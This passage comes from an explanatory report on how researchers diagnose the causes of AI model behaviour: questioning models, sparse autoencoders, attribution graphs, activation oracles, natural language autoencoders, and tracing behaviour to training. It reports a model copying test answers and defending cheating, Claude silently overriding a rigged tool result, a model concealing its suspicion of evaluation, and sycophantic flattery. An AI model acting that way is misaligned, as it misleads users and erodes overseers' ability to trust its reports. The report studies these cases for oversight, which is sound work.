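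An investigator needs to know how the developer trained a model before drawing conclusions from a chain of thought that doesn't mention shortcuts. If training penalized such mentions, their absence is weak evidence that the model took no shortcuts.

### Questions asked afterwards

A model's answer to a follow-up question can depend heavily on the question's wording. Karvonen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection and in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the Reddit posts, the hint was an opinion added by the user, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the test cases, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

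When asked whether its answer would change without the hint, Qwen3-8B answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. When asked an open-ended question about why it had given its answer, it almost never mentioned the hint. Even when the hint had changed the answer, the model cited it only 1% of the time on the Reddit posts and 9% on the exam questions. An investigator could therefore have concluded that the hint mattered or that it didn't, depending on which question they asked.

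An explanation can mention the hint and still be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts of the Reddit cases as an outside observer, it attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time. It was right only when the opinion had changed the answer, which is no better than chance. It would have scored perfectly on a test that left out the cases where the hint had not changed the answer. The PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed has the same problem, since a model that tends to accept blame might say this after any accident.

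The grammatical person of the question also affects the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking defended cheating in the number game only when asked about its own conduct. Asking both ways at least reveals the discrepancy.

Questioning an agent while it is still working can change what it does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math in general. It often copied answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but it stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took this change as a sign that the copying came from poor judgment rather than deliberate cheating. The result also means that investigators should question the model afterward, using a copy of the transcript, so that they don't alter the run they are studying.

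Developers question models after serious incidents, as they did with Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. The answers are most useful when they name something developers can change in an experiment. If a model attributes an odd reply to a phrase in the system prompt, developers can remove the phrase and generate 30 responses to see whether it had a large effect.

### Training models to report on themselves

Special training may make self-reports more accurate where ordinary training doesn't. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers to altered versions of a question. The method improved these predictions by 35 percentage points when the questions contained planted hints, but by only 2 points in a more general setting with benchmark questions. A model can apparently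 learn to mention hints, such as a professor's opinion, without becoming much more informative about anything else.

Karvonen and colleagues tried training on a wider range of causes. They turned thousands of CHIVE investigations of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B into yes/no questions. Each question followed one of the model's own responses and described an unexpected behavior, how often it occurred, and an edit to the prompt. It then asked whether the edit would change that rate by at least 30 points. The correct answers came from experiments that had already measured the effect. They trained each model on roughly 37,000 to 40,000 of these questions, half with the answer yes.

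Separately, they used the conclusions of the same investigations to train versions of both models to write open-ended explanations of their behavior. They then tested all the models on the planted hints, which had not been part of the training. The table gives the average accuracy over the Reddit posts and exam questions, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model and task | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as outside observer |
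|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, predicting whether the answer would change | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, predicting whether the answer would change | 55% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, explaining the answer | 52% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explaining the answer | 59% | 68% | 64% |

Accuracy understates how well the larger model learned to predict, because the model still answered yes too rarely. It recognized only 11% of the Reddit cases in which the user's opinion had mattered. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures only whether the model gives higher probabilities to cases where the answer is yes. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. They did slightly better than Opus on behaviors with vague causes, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 against 0.822 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 against 0.811.

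These gains might come from access to the model's own internal state or from learning facts about how it tends to behave. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen, and then trained both on an equal number about Llama. A model with useful access to its own state should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither did. Here the trained models resembled Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, whose explanations an observer could have given. The question remains open, because earlier work with the same two models found such an advantage on planted hints.

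Predicting an effect is also easier than explaining an output, because the yes/no question already names a possible cause. To explain an output, the model has to find the cause among everything in the prompt. A model could correctly predict that it would stop choosing *Phineas and Ferb* if the show were listed last, because it had learned that models favor the first item, and still give the show's fame as its reason when asked. Anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly, so a prediction is mainly useful for deciding which edits to try first.

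After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations blamed the user's opinion in 84% of the Reddit cases where it had mattered and in 82% of those where it had not, so the model had learned to name causes but not to recognize when they applied. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the trained models' explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones did worse than with the transcript alone, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had reported that self-explanations help with such predictions, but they studied classification of structured tables, where a model has only a few labeled features to choose from.

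Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. The explanations describe the version that the researchers investigated, and the trained version may behave differently. In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty on ordinary conversations, which kept Qwen3-8B's behavior in them almost unchanged while it learned to answer questions about itself. The penalty did not make the model's predictions more accurate, but it would let a developer add this training to a finished model with little change to the behavior that users see.

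## Reading the model's internal state

When investigators question a model, they only get more text from the system they are trying to explain. If they have the model's weights, they can instead examine its activations, which the network computes before it writes a word. One activation may contain thousands of numbers. It is hard to turn them into something a person can read, and to check whether that reading is right.

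### Breaking an activation into features

Reading the numbers one at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers because each concept has its own direction (a pattern across many numbers) and the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It rebuilds each activation *h* from a few features:

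*ĥ* = *b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how active the feature is (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*, or with the third alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*, so the penalty favors the single feature. Real SAEs are far larger, and OpenAI's researchers typically use one with 2 million features.

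*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training does not reward features for being understandable. A person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is most active and describing what they have in common. To test the label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be in new text.

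A label can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a feature in the electricity company's chatbot responds to any foreign address. If the only foreign addresses in the test texts were Portuguese, the label "Portuguese address" would predict the feature's activity perfectly.

Some researchers now doubt that networks mix concepts as thoroughly as the superposition hypothesis implies. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the high and low ends of a single unit's output) have one main function. If so, investigators could often interpret the network's own units directly and depend less on SAEs. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work solid but in some ways overstated, and notes that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies.

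### Testing whether a feature matters

A feature can be active and have no effect on the output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activation and see how the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) demonstrates the main techniques on GPT-2 small, an old model with 768 numbers per activation. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". It scored the correct name, here Mary, 3.7 higher on average than the other name, which makes the correct name about 40 times as likely.

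Patching copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Munigety took pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, copied the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how far this restored the first run's answer:

recovery = (gap after patching − gap in the second run) / (gap in the first run − gap in the second run)

The gap is the difference between the two names' scores. A recovery of 0 means the copied part made no difference, and 1 means it restored the answer completely. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, had a recovery of 1.02 on its own. Another had −0.54, so it worked against the correct answer. Patching can locate the parts of a network that carry some piece of information, but a part's recovery can't be read as its share of the credit.

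Munigety also trained a small SAE on these sentences and found features that were strongly active only when a particular name was the answer. Removing one of them lowered the gap by 0.67 on average in sentences where its name was the answer, and hardly affected the others. But after he removed 15 of them together, the model still got 98% of the sentences right, so it evidently had other ways to find the name, much as either phrase was enough in the Portuguese example.

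Across the ten features that Munigety examined most closely, the more exclusively a feature responded to one name, the smaller its effect tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). Rewording the sentences left the features active but cut the effect of removing them by more than half. The experiment used one small model on one narrow task, so the numbers will not carry over to a system like Claude. It still gives a clear reason not to treat an active feature with a convincing label as a cause.

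Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + *α* *d*

If *α* is negative, steering suppresses the feature. Researchers then sample many replies and compare how often the behavior occurs, much as they do after editing a prompt. Suppressing a feature tests whether the behavior depends on it, and strengthening the feature tests whether it can produce the behavior. Steering strongly in almost any direction can disturb a model, so a good experiment also steers in random directions for comparison.

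### Attribution graphs

An unusual output often depends on a chain of steps, and a list of active features doesn't show how the features connect. An attribution graph is a diagram of these connections. Each node is a feature, a piece of the input, or a possible output, and each arrow has a number that estimates how much one node contributed to the next.

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model produced "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap would probably have failed if the label or the arrow had been wrong.

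The graph describes a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate the original using features that people can inspect. The replacement may work differently inside even when it gives the same outputs as the original. The swap partly guards against this because the "Sacramento" answer came from the original Claude. Making a graph also took a great deal of human work for each prompt, so the method suits a single puzzling output better than a search through thousands of conversations.

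### Finding the features behind a bad reply

An investigator with an SAE of 2 million features cannot remove each feature in turn, because every removal requires another run of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI uses to narrow the search.

They define a feature's effect as the change in the loss *L* when the feature returns to its average level. The loss is low when the model finds a reply probable, so a feature that helped cause the reply should raise the loss when researchers take it away. The method estimates this change for all features at once:

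*δ<sub>i</sub>* = −(*g* · *d<sub>i</sub>*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *a* is the activation at one position in the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss *L*. If a feature's activation is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. When *L* is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, returning the feature to its average would make the reply about a third less likely.

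A feature gets a high score only if it could promote the reply and was more active than usual. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's usual and actual levels of activity. It can miss a feature whose effect has reached its maximum, for the same reason that plain gradients missed both phrases in the Portuguese example.

Many high-scoring features would have promoted any reply to the same prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample one reply to each prompt that shows the bad behavior and one that does not, and subtract the second reply's scores from the first's. They average the differences over many pairs and keep the 100 features with the largest averages. The normal reply is a foil in Lipton's sense, with the same history up to the point where the model starts to write.

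They tried this on two models:

- **Broad misalignment.** OpenAI had trained one model to give inaccurate health information, and it had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers used 35 pairs of replies. The words most closely related to the top features included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".
- **Undesirable validation.** The other model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers used 148 pairs.

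They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. Many of the features could make the misbehaving model behave better or push a well-behaved model toward the same fault. The researchers compared these features with the 100 that an earlier OpenAI method would have chosen, those whose activity differed most between the misbehaving and well-behaved models. In both cases the new method found more features that changed the behavior, and their average effect was larger. It also needs only one model to find its candidates, whereas the older method needs a closely related well-behaved model for comparison.

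The same feature ranked first in both cases. It also produced both faults more strongly than any other tested feature, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the passages in which it was most active as political argument and emotionally charged commentary. When the researchers steered with it, GPT-5 described the replies as provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric, so they named it the "provocative" feature. Someone who labeled it only from the passages might have called it a political feature and missed its connection to a chatbot that flatters its users.

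Steering shows that this feature can produce both hostility and excessive agreement. It doesn't explain why the same feature matters for both, a result Dupre la Tour and Mossing call surprising, or how training strengthened the feature.

### Asking questions about activations

SAEs and attribution graphs still take an expert to interpret, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason to develop tools that write sentences. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator takes activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's input in place of a few meaningless tokens, and adds a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

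*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles to answer questions about another model's activations, using about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about a system prompt the other model had received, some asked for a yes/no classification of a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then applied the oracles to models with secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads activations. The oracle had never seen activations from models with this extra training.

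The question can mislead an oracle. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess a plausible answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle confidently invented a reason for a reply about electronic locks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The answer can then be correct but tell the investigator nothing that a careful reader couldn't have worked out from the transcript.

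### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. It works like an ordinary autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is English text. It consists of two language models, both based on the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
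- The **reconstructor** reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. It contains just the layers of the original network up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that converts its result into the predicted activation.

For an activation *h* and a description *z*, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖<sup>2</sup>

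*R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so the loss compares directions and ignores size. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖<sup>2</sup>

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that reconstructing the activation from the description gives 70% less error than always guessing the average.

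The researchers begin training with a warm start, because a plain copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a word and, used as the verbalizer, writes nonsense. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

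Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. In the version for open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor converts each one back into an activation.
3. Each description earns a reward that is higher the closer its reconstruction comes to the original. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like those with above-average rewards.
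4. The reconstructor adjusts its own weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction need not be true

The loss depends only on whether the reconstructor can pick out the right activation from the description, so a description can lower the loss without being true or even readable.

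A low reconstruction error shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose some activations mean "reply in Russian", and the verbalizer always describes them as "the user is a native Russian speaker". The reconstructor would learn what these words stand for, and the loss would be as low as with an accurate description. Šekrst and Geld criticize NLAs on these grounds.

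Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one version of the problem, in which the two models develop a private code hidden in the wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks by comparing the usual reconstructor with one trained separately from the verbalizer. Such tests can expose a private code, but they don't detect false statements in plain English, which keep their meaning when translated.

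The text stays sensible mainly because of the warm start and the KL penalty. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. But the summaries used for the warm start contain Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model thinks, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Two diagnoses from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

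Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including its wrong-language replies. In the transcript that mentioned vodka, the NLA descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian, although the prompt was in English. Across all five transcripts, the descriptions almost never mentioned a foreign language other than the one the model eventually replied in, so the NLA probably wasn't naming languages at random.

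The odd notion that the user was secretly Russian helped the researchers predict that there were mismatched training examples before they found them. Such examples could teach a model to look for a user's "real" language.

This strongly supports using the NLA as a source of hypotheses, because the prediction was specific and the evidence came from outside the network. It supports the NLA's exact wording less strongly, because the activations may have represented a Russian user, a Russian reply or both. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" does not distinguish between these possibilities, but an investigator could try to do so by adding a sentence to the prompt in which the user says English is their first language.

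In the second case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The system prompt included a note that the user could not see tool outputs, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

Someone reading only the transcript could suspect that Claude had misread the result, noticed the error and silently corrected it, or set out to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the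 mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the "ends in 91" features had more influence. Two different methods therefore trace the number to Claude's own calculation. The graph has little bearing on whether Claude meant to mislead the user, because a model that planned to hide the discrepancy could also have taken 491 from its own calculation. The evidence about intent is the timing of the words in the NLA's descriptions.

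### How often the descriptions are false

The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements with no sign that they are false. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate.

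The NLA's claims about a text's theme were more often true than its claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, it correctly gave the theme but also named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Its false claims were usually still related to the subject.

Repetition is another clue. When the NLA was run on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. This is only a weak sign, since neighboring activations contain similar information and can lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake. Deleting a true claim also usually damages the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

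*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash divided each NLA description into claims and checked them against the text. More than three quarters of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it.

The descriptions were still informative. A reader model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text explained that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly referred to somebody's "actual full name" but gave the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

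Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs with Anthropic's method. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful, but they used different models and judges, so it is unclear whether the method itself makes confabulation worse.

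One possible reason is that the reconstructor is scored on a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor's best guess is the average of those that remain. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description earns no extra reward even though it is true and useful.

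Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, the description "east or west" now helps a great deal. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model under study | Anthropic's released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
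|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness of the descriptions, but well over half of its claims were still unsupported. These figures probably overstate how often NLAs are wrong about the activation itself, because the judge checked claims only against the text. A correct statement about the model's plans for the next sentence could therefore count as unsupported.

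### Claims about the model's own thinking

An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check and usually matter more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test without saying so. They examined 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token mentioned an evaluation. In ordinary Claude Code sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. This share fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test.

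These results show that the NLA detects something related to tests. Šekrst and Geld object that what it detects need not be a belief. An activation that represented only that a prompt sounds artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would react to all these changes in the same way.

The method can also miss a suspicion that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a reply that runs to thousands, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. So if an NLA does not detect a motive, that is poor evidence that the motive was absent.

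One way to test a claim about a plan is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the word with which the model normally ended the second line. The researchers rewrote the description so that it was about a mouse and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction for steering:

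*Δ* = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

They added this direction to the activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the poems became incoherent. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the reconstruction.

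The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction.

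Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest more modestly that the steering acts much like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief about the reward or a record of the instructions. The behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

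### What these tools are ready for

The computation an NLA requires limits how much of an incident it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A long agent session can easily exceed this, so investigators have to choose which passages to examine. Each NLA also reads only one layer, so it may miss information that the model uses at other layers. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning alone.

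NLAs are most useful early in an investigation, when investigators don't yet know what to look for. They can read the descriptions for recurring themes, then test any hypothesis these suggest with a prompt edit, an attribution graph or a search of the training data. Results so far are less encouraging on whether the tools also help people predict a model's behavior better than a careful reading of the transcript does.

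Large laboratories have begun to organize their research around such practical uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into the root causes of unwanted behavior. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

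According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

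## Tracing the behavior back to training

Editing prompts and reading activations can explain what a finished model did with an input. Neither explains why training produced that behavior, which developers need to know to change it in the next model. An engineer can edit a prompt and collect 30 new replies in minutes, but testing a suspected cause in the training data usually requires training a model again.

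### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. The check found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but these increases did not look alarming at the time.

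GPT-5.4 brought many more creatures, and this time the team looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of its mentions per response to everyone else's is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

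OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But training is only one possible explanation for the 78-fold difference. The prompt itself encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to compare replies that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The comparison covered how each reward had scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies without either word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

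Both groups of replies answered the same task, so the topic cannot explain the gap. But a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and it may have been rewarded for that rather than for the word. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the reply again would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for explaining the habit, because reinforcement learning also strengthens words that merely accompany whatever is rewarded. It matters more for the repair, because a reward for whimsy in general should have made other creatures more common too. A later search of training data found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the references to frogs were legitimate.

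The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared in responses to other users. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. This evidence is also correlational, since anything else in the same training run that favored goblins could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested the conclusion, but OpenAI does not report one.

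Experiments on small open models show that a habit can spread this way but does not always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, which resembles Nerdy, the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

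Across three training prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 if the model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. These models learned from written examples rather than a reward, so the numbers do not apply to ChatGPT. But the drop suggests that a habit spreads more easily once it is part of a model's general training.

OpenAI believes that a feedback loop caused this. The reward favored playful replies, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model began mentioning creatures more often. Some of its replies then became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it did not show how much they contributed to the habit.

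The behavior persisted in GPT-5.5 because the model's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet goblins and gremlins appeared in its outputs more often than in GPT-5.4's, so by then the behavior did not depend on the Nerdy prompt. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these references without changing the model's weights.

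OpenAI reports a result for only one intervention. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then dropped. If former Nerdy users then got goblins as rarely as everyone else, the shares above imply a fall of about two thirds. Retiring the personality changed the prompt but not the weights, so it tests only the prompt's contribution, not the reward's. OpenAI also addressed the suspected causes in training by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data, but it gives no rates for a model trained after those changes. The reward remains the best explanation because the comparison of scores shows a direct incentive for such mentions, but its share of the effect is unknown.

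### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had explained a broader change with less evidence. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

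OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The company said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

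Going back to the old model was an intervention that tied the behavior to the update, but it undid every change at once, so it could not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the changes may have done harm only in combination. However, the company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so a single change could have made the model more sycophantic and still looked beneficial.

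To find out, developers would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes. With three changes, testing every combination takes eight versions. OpenAI reports no such comparison and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It also doesn't report the reward scores for flattering and plain replies, which would have been equivalent to the test on creature words.

The suspicion about user ratings is plausible, but people don't always prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

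### Comparing versions of a model

Both investigations began by comparing a model with its predecessor. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this should be the standard way to explain a change in behavior. If *B*(*M<sub>t</sub>*) is the rate of a behavior in version *t*, the change is:

Δ*B* = *B*(*M<sub>t</sub>*) − *B*(*M<sub>t−1</sub>*)

A change in behavior between versions of a model can be called a behavioral shift if it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. For example, if three successive versions of a medical chatbot correctly recommend urgent care 80%, 90% and 20% of the time, and the threshold is 50 percentage points, only the change from the second version to the third is a shift. The investigator can then concentrate on what changed between those two versions. Investigators can also use a placebo control, such as an equal amount of training on unrelated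 data, because almost any further training changes a model somewhat.

Developers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training and measure the behavior in every copy. Outsiders can do this only for the few open models whose developers publish their checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three such models to study where sycophancy comes from. Most of it was present before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies and the one researchers usually blame. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's score before that stage was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine.

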